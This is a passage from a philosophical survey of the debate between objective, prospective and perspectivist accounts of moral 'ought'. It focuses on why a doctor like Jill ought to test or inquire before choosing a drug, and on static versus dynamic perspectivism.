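To give Jill a duty to test, then, the objectivist has to deny that giving B is one of her options. He might try to do this by restricting how options may be described. Schwarz argues in *The Mystery of Agency* that curing John is not an adequate description of anything Jill can choose, because she can't tell which choice would cure him. But Schwarz defends this restriction as part of judging her choice from her own perspective, where it keeps us from crediting her with knowledge she lacks. The restriction also leaves giving the drug in the packet marked B as an option, if we ignore remote possibilities such as an empty packet. If we judge that option by its actual outcome, it is still worth 50. It is worse than testing only if we judge it by its prospects, as prospectivists do.

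If the objectivist removes B anyway, on the ground that Jill can't use it to cure John reliably, he gets the right answers in the familiar cases, since A is the best remaining drug in Jackson's original case and testing is best when a test is available. But this restricted view ignores the stakes. Suppose that C, instead of killing John, would leave him with an outcome worth 39, only slightly worse than A, and that the test would involve a loss of 8. Guessing then has an expected value of 44.5, against 42 for testing and 40 for A. A sensible doctor would guess, but on the restricted view she has a duty to test, because she still can't reliably cure John by guessing.

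This reasoning is also hard to limit to B. Suppose that in Jackson's original case, without a test, John has an undetectable allergy that would make A fatal. With B and C removed, the best remaining option is to give him no drug. Jill can do that as easily as she can open the packet marked B, but if she tried to do what was best for John, she would give him A. If her ignorance about B means that giving B is not an option, her ignorance about the allergy should mean that giving no drug is not an option either. Repeating this reasoning will remove every act that her evidence would not lead her to choose.

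An objectivist could stop at B, but he would need a reason to treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. He would also have to accept that two doctors with the same drugs and the same patient can have different duties solely because one of them has read the journals, even though the objective view was supposed to tell us what a doctor ought to do whatever she knows.

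## The view that there are two kinds of ought

Many philosophers reject the assumption, shared by the replies so far, that "ought" has only one moral sense. They hold that Jill *objectively* ought to give John drug B, because it will cure him, and that she *subjectively* ought to order the blood test, because that is the sensible choice given what she knows. On this view, both claims are true and they don't conflict.

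Sepielli, in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, illustrates the idea with the 2000 NFL draft. Teams picked 198 players before Tom Brady, who became one of the greatest quarterbacks ever. The San Francisco 49ers picked Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played for them in the regular season. In one sense they should have picked Brady, and in another they were right to pick Carmazzi, given what anyone could have known. Sepielli calls philosophers who accept both senses "Dividers", and those who argue about which sense is correct "Debaters". Moore, Graham, Zimmerman and Mason are Debaters. Smith, Derek Parfit and Sepielli are Dividers.

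### What the second ought is for

In *Subjective Rightness*, Smith imagines security guards in a skyscraper that an aircraft has hit. One guard expects the lifts to fail and sends the workers down the stairs. The lifts keep running, but the stairs take too long and the workers all die. Another guard also expects the lifts to fail and sends her ex-husband's firm down in them out of spite, but they all survive. People want to call each act both right and wrong, which is a contradiction unless "right" has two senses.

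A third guard is unsure, because he thinks the lifts have an 80 per cent chance of failing and the stairs a 50 per cent chance of being too slow. His moral code requires him to save the workers, but he can't tell how to do it. He needs an ought that he can use, and in this subjective sense he ought to choose the stairs. The subjective ought also explains why he is not to blame if the workers die. He can't say he believed the stairs were objectively right, because he didn't, but he did what was most appropriate given what he did believe.

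Others give the second ought a larger or smaller role. Parfit distinguishes "fact-relative" and "belief-relative" senses of "ought", and thinks people can ignore the fact-relative sense when deciding what to do. According to Mason, Julia Driver agrees that Jill ought to do what is prospectively best, but holds that this ought depends on the objective one, which we need to explain why Jill would be better off with more information. Feldman's *True and Useful* (2012) keeps the objective ought as the true account of obligation and adds a practical level, a method for choosing that people can apply when they lack the relevant facts. Sepielli thinks that what someone subjectively ought to do is her best *try* at doing what she has objective reason to do.

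### How two oughts handle checking

On all these views, Jill's goal is to do what she objectively ought to do, which is to give John the cure. She can't identify the cure without testing, so she subjectively ought to test. For this to work, the theory has to define the subjective ought carefully.

Suppose an act is subjectively right when it is more likely than any alternative to be objectively right. Jill's test has no chance of being objectively right, so this definition would never require her to run it. Smith rejects the definition because, like Zimmerman's rough first formulation of the prospective view, it leaves out how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

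A similar question arises for Sepielli's "best try", since Jill knows that if she tests, she will not do what she objectively ought to do. The answer must be that objective reasons come in degrees. Testing and then giving B is certain to achieve nearly everything she has objective reason to achieve. If only the very best act counted as success, her best try would be to guess.

On a suitable definition, the subjective ought requires ordinary checks. In *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, Smith describes Brad, a physician's assistant who is treating a migraine. The clinic uses two drugs, one injected into a muscle and the other into a vein. Brad confuses them and, without reading the label, injects the vein drug into the patient's arm muscle. She gets gangrene and loses the arm. Brad objectively ought to have injected the drug into a vein. Smith thinks he also subjectively ought to have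 read the label first, even though he felt sure he remembered the method, because reading it would have been no trouble and he knew how much was at stake.

The second ought can be too subjective to serve this purpose. Feldman imagines a "Moral Guide" who declines to comment on a reckless person's policy and tells her only what she ought to do given her own moral views. The Guide might then tell a doctor who saw nothing wrong with gambling with her patients that she ought to guess. Chappell, in *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012), objects that such a person ought to revise her views. Instructions that even the most misguided person can follow will sometimes be instructions to act badly.

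Dividers therefore give much the same explanation as prospectivists of why Jill ought to test. The argument from checking gives them a reason to accept an ought that depends on the agent's beliefs or evidence, but no reason to think it is the only ought.

### Does Jill need one answer?

As Smith explains, Zimmerman's main objection to this view is that it gives an equivocal answer to Jill's question. She asks what she ought to do in the sense that concerns her as a conscientious person, and "objectively one thing, subjectively another" doesn't answer that. Kiesewetter, who is concerned with the "ought" that concludes deliberation, makes the same objection.

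The objection is strongest in cases like Jill's. She knows that she objectively ought not to test and that she subjectively ought to, so she seems to need a third "ought" to choose between them. If she didn't know what she objectively ought to do, she could follow only the subjective ought.

Sepielli replies that no one in Jill's position would feel this conflict, because a judgement about what she subjectively ought to do already takes the objective considerations into account. He borrows John Broome's analogy between spreading value over people and over the ways the world might be. If the two possibilities, that B is the cure and that C is, were two people with a claim on Jill's choice, giving B would be worth 50 to one and −100 to the other, giving C would be the reverse, and testing would be worth 46 to each. Neither would put testing first, but a fair judge would choose it. The judge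 wouldn't have to decide between fairness and the two people's first choices, because she would already have weighed those choices in deciding what was fair.

This seems right about Jill's state of mind, but it concedes a good deal to Zimmerman. If the subjective judgement settles what Jill should do, it is the single answer he was asking for. Jill also doesn't need the objective ought when she learns that B is the cure, because she then ought to give B in the subjective sense too.

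### Is a known objective ought the better guide?

A Divider might still say that the objective ought has more authority, and that people fall back on the subjective one only when they don't know the facts. Sepielli suggests something like this when he says that a person who is sure what she objectively ought to do can simply do it, and that it would be incoherent for her to think she subjectively ought to do anything else.

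In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer argue that this is false, using a version of a well-known case. Floodwater threatens 100 miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and a rescuer has no idea which. If she blocks their shaft, she saves them all. If she blocks the other one, they all drown. If she blocks neither, ten die. She subjectively ought to block neither, since saving 90 for certain is better than an even chance of saving 100.

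Muñoz and Spencer then add the principle that if someone ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, she ought to do the other too. For example, someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. The rescuer objectively ought to block a particular shaft, so she objectively ought to block a shaft. She knows this for certain even though she doesn't know where the miners are, and yet she subjectively ought not to block one.

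The blood test has the same structure. Giving B at once entails skipping the test, so Jill objectively ought to skip it. She can know this without knowing which drug is the cure. So if a known objective ought were the better guide, she should skip the test.

One could limit the authority of the objective ought to fully specific acts, such as blocking one particular shaft. Muñoz and Spencer think this leaves the objective ought too little authority, since people rarely have a duty to do something in one exact way, and general objective oughts are sometimes good guides. In another example, 100 climbers are in one of two caves. If a rescue team tries the wrong cave first, 50 will die, and if it has no snowmobiles, ten more will die on the way down. The leader doesn't know which cave to try, but she knows that she objectively ought to send snowmobiles, and she should send them.

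The difference is that snowmobiles save ten lives whichever cave the team tries first, whereas blocking a shaft may save everyone or no one. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that the authority comes from objective *value*, not from the objective ought itself. But Jill cannot decide by objective value alone. She knows that giving the cure at once has a higher value than testing, but she also has to consider how likely she is to pick the cure.

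In *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), Chappell instead rejects the principle about entailment. Whether the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which one she would block, and if she would block the wrong one, she ought not to block one. Chappell also criticises the idea that a person objectively ought to do whatever she ought to do if she knew all the facts. Taken strictly, it implies that nobody ever objectively ought to learn anything. Muñoz and Spencer allow an exception where the aim is to remove ignorance for its own sake, but this doesn't cover Jill, who wants to cure John.

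In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest thinking of the objective ought as the advice of an omniscient being. Chappell's version of this test allows the adviser to answer only yes or no to the question "Should I do this?" If Jill asks whether to order the test, the adviser knows that "no" would lead her to give A, worth 40, and "yes" would lead to an outcome worth 46. The adviser should therefore say yes, so in this sense Jill objectively ought to test. But the adviser should also say yes if she asks whether to give B at once, and she can't do both. Actualists ran into the same difficulty when they compared reading the journals with not reading them. Chappell accepts that "ought" has several legitimate senses and suspects that the dispute is largely about terminology.

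### Smith's two objections to Zimmerman

If the subjective ought settles what Jill should do, a prospectivist may wonder why anyone needs the objective one. Smith answers that no single ought can serve every purpose, and that Zimmerman's argument against the objective view would also refute his own view.

Smith objects that Jill should give the safe drug even if she is 99.998 per cent sure that doing so is wrong, so becoming certain should make no difference. Zimmerman might reply that his premise about conscientious people concerns belief, not certainty. But most people who are 99.998 per cent sure of something believe it, so the premise would then rule out the safe drug even before Jill is certain.

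Her other objection uses the case of Harry, a doctor who chooses the least dangerous option although a colleague has told him that it isn't prospectively best. In Smith's own version, his patient has a tremor and the least dangerous option is to do nothing. Harry knows how good or bad each possible result would be, but not how likely each one is.

| Harry's choice | Cure | No cure | Possible harm | Worst total |
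|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10 | −10 | Loses use of right foot (−20) | −30 |
| Treatment F | 10 | −10 | Loses use of left hand (−100) | −110 |
| Treatment G | 10 | −10 | Loses use of right hand (−150) | −160 |

Smith gives probabilities the colleague might have in mind, on which not treating is worth −24 and F is worth 7. But the colleague doesn't pass these on, and Harry can't get them. For all he knows, either F or G could be best.

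Harry gives no treatment and so avoids risking the loss of a hand. Yet he knows that this is wrong on the prospective view, just as Jill knows that giving A is wrong on the objective view. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the prospective view must be false. The correct theory would be one that Harry can apply, such as the minimax rule, on which people should minimize the worst possible loss.

Smith doesn't believe this conclusion. Someone could use the same argument against the minimax rule by imagining a doctor who knows even less than Harry, so she concludes that the argument is faulty whichever theory it supports. She thinks an objective principle needs several subjective principles, ranked in order, and that an agent should follow the highest one she can use with the information she has. Jill can use expected value, so she subjectively ought to test. Harry can't, so he should use something like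 the minimax rule instead.

In his 2008 book, Zimmerman said that people who don't know what is prospectively best ought to do it anyway, and he admitted that this answer was unhelpful. An objectivist could give Jill the same answer. Smith argues that the prospective view is attractive only because people can use it when they can't use the objective one.

### Zimmerman's revision

Harry's case led Zimmerman, in his 2014 book, to tie duty to the justified degrees of belief that an agent has actually formed. Harry has formed none about how likely the harms are, so some principle that doesn't use probabilities determines his duty, and whichever treatment he gives, he will believe that he is acting wrongly.

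The revision also solves a problem about checking. Suppose Harry's evidence did support the colleague's figures, F was his best option, and he could work out the figures in a few minutes at a loss of 1. If duty depends on everything his evidence supports, giving F at once is worth 7 and working out the figures first is worth 6, so working them out first would be wrong, for the same reason that testing is wrong on the objective view. On the revised view, Harry has no duty to give F until he has worked out the figures, so he may have a duty to work them out.

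A drawback of this view is that a person's duties depend on what she happens to have worked out or remembered. Suppose Jill promises to ring John with his test result and then forgets the promise. She may have no justified belief that makes ringing him her best option, but it is hard to accept that forgetting ends her duty to ring him.

### Mason's answer and the argument from risk

Mason points out that Harry's case doesn't threaten a theory like Jackson's, which uses the agent's actual beliefs. The colleague's remark tells Harry what is best given the colleague's information, but giving no treatment is still best given Harry's own. The case does threaten the version she prefers, on which duty depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would believe. This doesn't worry her, because she thinks a theory of rightness sets a goal that some people won't be able to work out how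 to reach. In her view, Harry's case shows only that we also need a subjective ought for people in his position.

This brings Mason's view close to Smith's, except that it has the prospective ought in place of the objective one. It also means she can't defend prospectivism on the ground that people can always use it. She argues instead from what consequentialists care about.

Mason imagines a tennis player with three strategies. One will win her a lot of points but not the match. Of the other two, one will bring a resounding victory and the other a heavy defeat, and she doesn't know which is which. She should gamble on one of those two, because in tennis only winning counts. Mason calls the moral equivalent "bestness fetishism", the view that only the largest possible amount of good matters. But consequentialists care about *how much* good there is, and John is far better off partly cured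 than dead. Similarly, a company that wanted only to make money would program its investment software to balance possible gains against possible losses, not to maximise the chance of the largest possible gain. Mason concludes that if the amount of good is what matters, which act is right must depend partly on risk.

Her argument doesn't extend to absolute duties. If someone must honour her parents and doesn't know which act would honour them, an absolutist has no second-best act to recommend. Mason compares this to a recipe for a sponge cake, which might list brown sugar as a substitute for white but can't include a substitute for eggs.

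Bestness fetishism looks even stranger when the agent can check before acting. If the tennis player could find out which strategy would win by giving up a few points early on, even she would do it, because she would still win the match. A bestness fetishist in Jill's place would not order the test, because testing would lead to an outcome worth 46, and she would count anything short of the best as a failure, just as she would count death.

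Few objectivists are bestness fetishists. Graham, for example, grades wrongs by how serious they are. Mason replies that if such a ranking shows how much worse one wrong is than another, it is just a ranking of outcomes. She suggests calling B the "best" drug and keeping "right" for what Jill should do. A Divider could accept all of this and still call B objectively right, though Mason would object that "objectively right" adds nothing to "best".

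### What is left to argue about

Sepielli considers whether the Debaters are asking a real question. If they are asking what is right without qualification, then whatever the answer, people will use objective considerations when they are certain and subjective ones when they are not. Jill, for example, will order the test either way. The unqualified notion is therefore an "idle wheel" in deciding how to act.

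Debaters can answer that judgements of right and wrong have other uses, since people apologise, pay compensation and stop others from acting because of them. If Jill guesses B and cures John, whether she owes him an apology may depend on whether she acted wrongly. Dividers can reply that we should ask directly when people ought to apologise, without first settling what "wrong" means. Sepielli leaves this to moral theory, so his argument shows that the dispute makes little difference to deliberation, but it doesn't show that the dispute is empty.

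Chappell, in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), goes further and suggests that the debate may rest on a confusion. On this view, a conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees, and she is right to decide what to do by asking what she subjectively ought to do. Objectivists stress the first point, and their opponents stress the second.

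Chappell also rejects Graham's assumption that a conscientious person's ultimate concern is to avoid wrongdoing. Suppose Jill expects that tomorrow, out of laziness, she will give another patient the safe drug without ordering a test. She then learns that the laboratory may have to close, in which case giving the safe drug would be right on the prospective view. If she cared above all about not acting wrongly, she would hope that the laboratory closed, whereas a doctor who cared about her patient would hope that it stayed open.

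## Which evidence counts, and what an inquirer is trying to find out

If someone asked Jill why she wanted the laboratory to stay open, she would probably say that a test would help her find out what she ought to do. This answer is a problem for prospectivists, even though they better explain why she ought to test.

In the case where the pharmacy is closed for the night, Jill has until the next afternoon to choose a drug. If she stays up reading the journals, she will learn that B is the cure. On the objective view, she ought to give B whether or not she reads, so reading is a way of finding out what she ought to give. On an evidence-relative view, the answer seems to depend on the evidence she will have when she gives the drug. She ought to give B if she reads and A if she goes to bed, because that is the drug her evidence will favour, so she can reach a true answer either way. Kiesewetter,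 who defends perspectivism, admits that on this account she could just as well do nothing, or even destroy evidence to get a clear conclusion.

He separates this puzzle from the question of why Jill ought to read. Prospectivists can answer that question, because reading and then giving B is worth 46, while sleeping and then giving A is worth 40. They still have to explain how reading could help her *find out* which drug she ought to give, if reading changes which drug that is.

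### Advice from someone who knows more

The same difficulty arises when Jill asks somebody else. Suppose her colleague Jack knows that B is the cure. If she asks him what she ought to do, he will naturally say she ought to give B, and no other advice would be any good. But relative to Jill's evidence when she asks, she ought to give A, so it seems a prospectivist has to call Jack's answer false.

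Graham, who calls his 2021 defence of objectivism tentative, uses this to argue for it. In his example, he has promised Kenneth that he will turn on a certain light at 6 p.m. It is now 6 p.m., but all his evidence indicates that it isn't. A friend who knows all this tells him that he is morally obliged to turn on the light, and Graham thinks she is right. Since no plausible theory that ties duty to his beliefs or evidence gives him this duty, he concludes that objectivism is true. The example reflects a general observation that when people learn more about a choice, they think they are learning what their obligations were all along.

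In 2008 Zimmerman replied that such an adviser tells a lie, but one that she ought to tell. This explains why she should say it but not why it seems true, and a person who later learned the time would hardly feel that his friend had lied to him. Mason calls the reply clumsy and offers another. She thinks Graham begs the question by assuming that the friend speaks truly, which perspectivists deny. On her account, "you ought to turn on the light" is short for a report that the evidence, from the friend's point of view, favours turning it on. She supports this by imagining that a reliable colleague told Jill that she ought to prescribe B. Jill would ask what the evidence was, rather than simply obey or answer that the claim was false on her own evidence.

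That describes well what Jill would do next, but it means that Jack is answering a different question from the one Jill asked. Kiesewetter discusses an objection of this kind from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Suppose Jill has concluded that she ought to give A, and Jack says, "No, you ought to give B." He seems to disagree with her, and she may well reply that he is right and take back her conclusion. But if her claim was about what her evidence supports and his was about what his evidence supports, they never disagreed, and she has nothing to take back.

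Prichard and Ross suggested that an adviser who tells someone what he ought to do is anticipating a duty that the advice itself will create. A recent version compares this to telling a driver "you want to go left at the light", when the driver will want to go left only once he has heard the directions. Kiesewetter thinks this account concedes too much, because it still implies that the adviser's answer is false when he gives it.

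### The evidence at the time of the act

Kiesewetter's solution starts from the fact that a duty to act is a duty to act at some time. Because an agent's evidence changes, a perspectivist has to decide whether the relevant evidence is what she has when somebody judges what she ought to do or what she has when she acts. Kiesewetter chooses the time of the act. His view, *static perspectivism*, is that an agent ought to do something at a certain time if and only if she ought to do it relative to the evidence available to her at that time.

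Jack can then say truly, and literally, that Jill ought to give B, because she will have heard him by the time she gives a drug. Graham's argument also loses a premise. His claim that he has no evidence that it is 6 p.m. describes his situation before his friend speaks. By the time he reaches for the switch, she has told him that it is, so an evidence-relative theory can imply that he has a duty to turn on the light.

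There are independent reasons for holding that the evidence at the time of the act is what counts. If researchers discover years later which drug would have cured John, that doesn't affect what Jill ought to have done, at least for anyone drawn to perspectivism. And if Jill knows that somebody in the room could tell her which drug is the cure, it would be odd for her to say that she ought to give A. She would say that she didn't yet know what she ought to do.

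The objective and static views give different verdicts when advice doesn't get through. Suppose Jack is out of earshot. Kiesewetter holds that Jill ought to give A, and that Jack should agree, however much he regrets being unable to reach her. If Jill hears Jack but doesn't trust him, what she ought to do depends on whether her mistrust is reasonable. She ought to give A if it is, but B if it isn't, because she would then believe him if she were using her rational capacities properly.

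On Zimmerman's figures, Jill ought to give B only if she is justified in being more than about 93 per cent confident that Jack is right. If she is justified in being only 90 per cent confident, she ought to give A, and Jack is mistaken when he insists that she ought to give B, although he is right about the drug. Objectivists will say that he is right about both. But if Jack thought about how little evidence Jill had, he would not want his own doctors to act on such odds.

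More awkwardly, the static view implies that a bystander who knows that B is the cure, and has decided to keep it to himself, can truly tell Jill that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter replies that the remark is true but misleading, because people who tell someone what she ought to do generally imply that they are relying on the best information they could give her. This seems right, but it does not yet explain why the bystander would help Jill with her question by telling her about B, since she will have a true answer either way.

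### The evidence she would have if she inquired as she ought

The case in which Jill can spend the night reading journals raises the same problem without an adviser. On the static view, if she is going to sleep, she ought to give A tomorrow, and she has nothing to discover.

One remedy would be to make Jill's duty depend on the best evidence she could have by tomorrow. Kiesewetter rejects this with a variation on the case. Jill's evidence favours searching the journals, but they contain nothing useful. Unknown to her, a former colleague worked out the answer a few days ago, and she could get it with one telephone call. The remedy implies that she ought to give B. But if she does what her evidence supports at every stage, she will never make the call and will never be in a position to give B responsibly.

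He therefore proposes *dynamic perspectivism*, on which what an agent now ought to do later depends on the evidence she would have by then if she sought evidence as she ought to in the meantime. The evidence in the journals counts because Jill ought to read them, but the evidence she would get from the telephone call does not, because nothing she knows suggests making it.

Kiesewetter follows Jill through an evening, a morning and an afternoon. In the evening her evidence supports reading, and reading would show her that B is the cure. Instead she goes to bed. By morning too little time is left to learn anything useful before she must choose in the afternoon. The views then give these answers to the question of which drug she ought to give in the afternoon:

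| When the question arises | Objective view | Static view | Dynamic view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, with time to read | B | A | B |
| Morning, too late to read | B | A | A |
| Afternoon, when she must choose | B | A | A |

If she had read the journals, every entry would be B. The important entry is the one for the evening on the dynamic view. It is already true that evening that Jill ought to give B the next day, although she doesn't know it and could find out by reading. If the journals contained nothing useful, the entry would be A, and reading would help to establish that too. Burning the journals would leave her question unanswered and stop her from doing what, as of that evening, she ought to do the next day.

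The dynamic view makes the truth of an "ought" depend on the time at which it holds as well as the time of the act. Kiesewetter thinks this is harmless, because if he promises on Tuesday to help someone move house on Wednesday, he has a reason on Tuesday that he didn't have on Monday. His definition explains one "ought" by another, but this doesn't start a regress. When the question is what Jill ought to do *now*, she has no time to inquire first, so her present evidence determines the answer.

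He also derives the view from two simpler ideas. The first is that a strategy is optimal if someone who carried it out would at each moment be doing what she ought, given the evidence she would have then. The second is that a person now ought to do a later act if and only if it belongs to every optimal strategy open to her. In the evening, Jill's only optimal strategy is to read and then give B. The next morning, her only optimal strategy is to give A.

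The overnight change fits what people would say to Jill at each point, though it may look suspicious. In the evening, a friend could tell her she ought to read up on the drugs and give John the right one. The next afternoon, after she has slept, no friend would want her to make up for her laziness by gambling with his life.

### Zimmerman's reading of the question

Zimmerman revised his account of advice in his 2014 book. In *What Kind of Perspectivism?*, Kiesewetter argues that the new account still uses the wrong evidence.

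Zimmerman notes that when Jill asks Jack what she ought to do, she is asking about something she will do a little later. He interprets her as asking what her duty would then be if, in the meantime, both she and Jack did what they ought. Jack ought to share what he knows, so the correct answer is B, and he can give it without lying.

In Kiesewetter's counterexample, "Jackass", Jill asks Jack for advice, and he knows which drug is the cure but refuses to tell her. If he had told her, as he ought to have, she would have a duty to give B or C, depending on what he said. She therefore knows that A is not the answer to her question as Zimmerman interprets it, yet a conscientious doctor would still give A. Zimmerman used this pattern against the objective view, and here it counts against his own account of what Jill is asking.

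He could avoid this problem by leaving out Jack's conduct and asking only what Jill's duty would be if *she* did what she ought in the meantime. A would then be the right answer in Jackass. But it is hard to see why "What ought I to do?" should have this complicated meaning when she speaks to Jack and a simpler one when she thinks to herself. If she mutters the question and then puts it to Jack, she is asking the same thing both times.

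Kiesewetter thinks the one good reason for the complicated reading is that it states a duty Jill *already* has to do something later. People rely on such duties all the time. Suppose someone promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and on Tuesday wants to take a trip that would make helping impossible. She reasons that she ought to help on Friday and so ought not to leave. If she is weak and is going to leave anyway, she won't have a duty on Friday, because by then she won't be able to help. So her reasoning must start from a duty she has on Tuesday. Likewise, Jill's duty in the evening to give B the next day doesn't depend on whether she will have read the journals.

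Zimmerman can't easily accept this, because he holds that all present duties, including those about later acts, depend on present evidence. Kiesewetter knows of no argument for making duties about later acts depend on present evidence. He suggests keeping Zimmerman's theory for what people ought to do now, and letting duties about later acts depend on the evidence people would have if they did as they ought. This seems a clear improvement, and it doesn't weaken the prospectivist's treatment of Jackson's case.

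### Evidence possessed and evidence available

Even when the question is only what Jill ought to do now, prospectivists disagree about what counts as her evidence. Some count only the evidence she possesses, while others also count available evidence she hasn't yet taken in. Fassio, in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration*, calls the two positions actual and potential perspectivism.

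If an agent's duty depends only on the evidence she has, it seems she can escape a duty by getting rid of evidence. Suppose Jill knows that B is the cure, and so ought to give it, but would rather not, perhaps because B has to be prepared by hand. She drinks until she has forgotten which drug is the cure. On this view, when she sobers up, she ought to give A.

A prospectivist has a good answer to this. Before Jill started drinking, she could have given John an outcome worth 50, and afterwards the best she can do for him is worth 40. Drinking until she forgets lowers the prospects by 10, the same amount that a perfect test would raise them, so she ought not to do it. She gets out of one duty only by violating another, and John can hold that against her. But he couldn't reasonably wish that, once she had forgotten, she had picked B or C at random.

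Errol Lord gives a harder example, in which a father is reading a magazine at breakfast when his wife, ten feet away, tells him clearly that he must collect their son from school that day. He is too absorbed to take it in, and his son is left waiting at the school. Lord thinks the father ought to have collected him, because he was in a position to know that he had to. If the father's duties depended only on the information he took in, he would have had no duty to collect his son.

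So there is some reason to count evidence that a person could easily have, but philosophers disagree about how far to extend this. Lord includes what the person would come to know by attending properly to her own beliefs and experiences. Judith Jarvis Thomson later held that people ought to do only what some human being could know they ought to do. Kiesewetter objects that a doctor who believed this, and knew that someone could tell B from C, would have to conclude that she ought not to give A, just as an objectivist would.

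Counting available evidence as the agent's own also removes the duty to check, as it did when Harry had yet to work out his probabilities. Suppose John's laboratory report, which says that B is the cure, is lying unopened in Jill's tray. If the report already counts as her evidence, she ought to give B without taking the time to open it, even though she can only guess at the cure until she reads it.

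### Two test results and time for one

Fassio argues that potential perspectivism also fails on its own terms. He starts from the point that a person can be in a position to know each of two things without being in a position to know both together. She may have time to look into only one, or learning one may make it impossible to know the other. For example, someone glancing at a bush might be able to find out that it has seven blossoms, or to tell by introspection that she doesn't know how many it has, but she can't know both at once.

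Naoko, a doctor, has the results of two tests on a patient whose condition is getting worse. The first result alone would decisively favour cure X, the second alone cure Y, and the two together cure Z. Naoko has time to read and interpret only one result, and she can prescribe only one cure. Which cure ought she to prescribe if each result is already available to her?

If the answer is Z, her duty depends on a combination of facts that she can't take in, which is what perspectivists wanted to avoid. If she ought to prescribe X and also ought to prescribe Y, she can't do what she ought. Fassio considers the more attractive reply that she may prescribe either. But the first result counts decisively against Y, and the second counts decisively against X, so neither supports a free choice. A potential perspectivist can't deny that such cases arise. In a realistic example, a paramedic is searching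 an ambulance for a bandage that is in plain view. She could easily notice the bandage, which would be a decisive reason to take it, or notice that she hasn't seen it, which would be a decisive reason to look elsewhere.

Fassio credits an anonymous reviewer with another proposal, which is close to Kiesewetter's dynamic view. On this proposal, Naoko should start from what she already knows, which supports reading one of the results. Until she has read one, both X and Y are open to her. Afterwards she ought to prescribe the cure that result supports. The same verdict follows from Kiesewetter's notion of an optimal strategy. Reading the first result and prescribing X is one optimal strategy, and reading the second and prescribing Y is another, so neither cure is part of both.

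Fassio grants that this account of Naoko's case is intuitive but thinks the problem arises again for the father at breakfast. If he ought to be listening, what his wife said is a reason for him to go to the school. But he knows that he heard nothing from her, which is a reason not to go. He can't know both facts, and they support opposite acts.

The dynamic view seems able to handle this. At breakfast, the relevant evidence is what the father would have later if he listened as he ought. He would then know that he has to collect his son, and it would be false that he had heard nothing. Later in the day, if he didn't listen and nothing has since alerted him, the relevant evidence is what he has, which doesn't include his wife's words. The theory doesn't have to combine the two facts at either time.

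The drawback is that by the time school ends, the father has no duty to be there. He violated a duty at breakfast, but it may seem too lenient to fault him only for that. To strengthen the objection, Lord supposes that the father had no reason to listen to anything his wife said that morning, and judges that it would be equally wrong for him not to go. This is much less clear, because if he had no reason to listen, it is difficult to say what he should have done differently, apart from happening to hear her.

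Fassio also mentions a cook who boils lobsters alive, doesn't know that it causes them excruciating pain and has no reason to look into it. He reports the intuition that such ignorance at most excuses the cook. On the dynamic view, the cook has no duty to stop, and a prospectivist has to accept that. She can add that hardly anyone who cooks live animals is in this position, since even a small chance of causing great pain makes an easy inquiry worthwhile.

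### What Jill wants to know

Kiesewetter concedes that the dynamic view does not solve the whole puzzle. It explains how Jill can find out what she ought to do by looking for evidence, but not how Jack can help her find this out by telling her something she would never have discovered, however well she inquired. Jill ought to give A, and can know this, unless Jack tells her, in which case she ought to give B and can know that too.

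Kiesewetter answers that Jill cares about more than reaching a true conclusion about her duty. She also cares about John's health, and how good it would be for John to be cured doesn't depend on anybody's evidence. What would in fact be best is still an ideal that people strive for when they deliberate, although it doesn't settle what they ought to do. Kiesewetter compares this with belief. When a fair coin has landed out of sight, a person who cares about the truth ought to believe neither that it landed heads nor that it landed tails, although one of those beliefs would be true. Jill wants better information because she wants John to be cured, and Jack helps her achieve that.

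An objectivist may say that this concedes her view, because an inquirer is looking for what is objectively best. She is, but prospectivists never denied that there is an objectively best option. Mason gives Julia Driver a similar answer, that more information would be better for Jill simply because the outcome would have more good in it.

Schneider (2026), in *Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge*, argues that Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star's theory of reasons does need an "ought" that stays fixed as evidence comes in. On their view, a reason to do or believe something just is evidence that one ought to do or believe it. In one example, Anna has strong evidence that there is no cat in her drawer, and then gets new evidence that there may be one. If what she ought to believe depends on her evidence, "Anna ought to believe that there is no cat in the drawer" means something different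 before and after, so she can't have been adding to her evidence for a single claim about what she ought to believe. Schneider concludes that Kearns and Star can't tie "ought" to evidence in this way. He adds that someone who rejects their theory can easily avoid the problem by saying that Anna's evidence is about the cat throughout, and that at each stage she draws a conclusion about what to believe.

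Jill can say the same about the drugs. She reads the journals to find out which drug will cure John, and the answer is B throughout the night, whatever she reads. When she says that she is finding out what she ought to give, she may mean only that once she knows which drug will cure him, she can conclude what she ought to give.

The objection about destroying evidence is also weaker than it seems, because objectivists face a version of it. Suppose Jill pours B and C down the sink. Drug A is now the best drug she can give, so on the objective view she ought to give it, and she knows this. She has settled her question, just as she could have by burning the journals. An objectivist will say that she ought not to have poured the drugs away, because John could have had a complete cure. A prospectivist will say that she ought not to burn the journals, because John would then lose his best chance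 of one. Neither has to assume that her real aim was a true belief about her duty.

Objectivism gives the simplest account of some remarks, such as "I thought I ought to give A, but I was wrong." The dynamic view can account for many of these remarks but not all of them, which counts in objectivism's favour. This advantage is small compared with objectivism's difficulty with the duty to investigate. If the pharmacy is open and Jill can treat John at once, the objectivist agrees that she would learn from the journals what she ought to do, but still has to say that she ought not to read them.

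## Whether belief-relative theories of duty can require checking

The objectivist's trouble with the open pharmacy suggests that people can have a duty to check only if duty depends on the agent's own standpoint. Holly Smith (2014) argues nearly the reverse about one large group of theories. She says that "subjective deontological theories", such as Prichard's and Ross's, have a "fatal flaw" because they can't properly require anyone to seek information before acting. Deontological theories start from duties, such as keeping promises and treating people justly, instead of from the goodness of outcomes. In an objective version, people have a duty to keep their promises, while in a subjective, or belief-relative, version, their duty is to do what they *believe* will keep them.

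Belief-relative versions seem easier to follow. Swenson points out that people can easily break a promise by accident, but can hardly fail by accident to do what they believe will keep it. Smith thinks objective versions explain inquiry better, since they can derive a duty to check from the later duties that checking would help someone fulfil.

Smith accepts that people have duties to investigate before acting. In *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, she says that we should often put off a moral decision until we know more, much as a country planning a war should wait until its army is ready.

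### A separate duty to inquire

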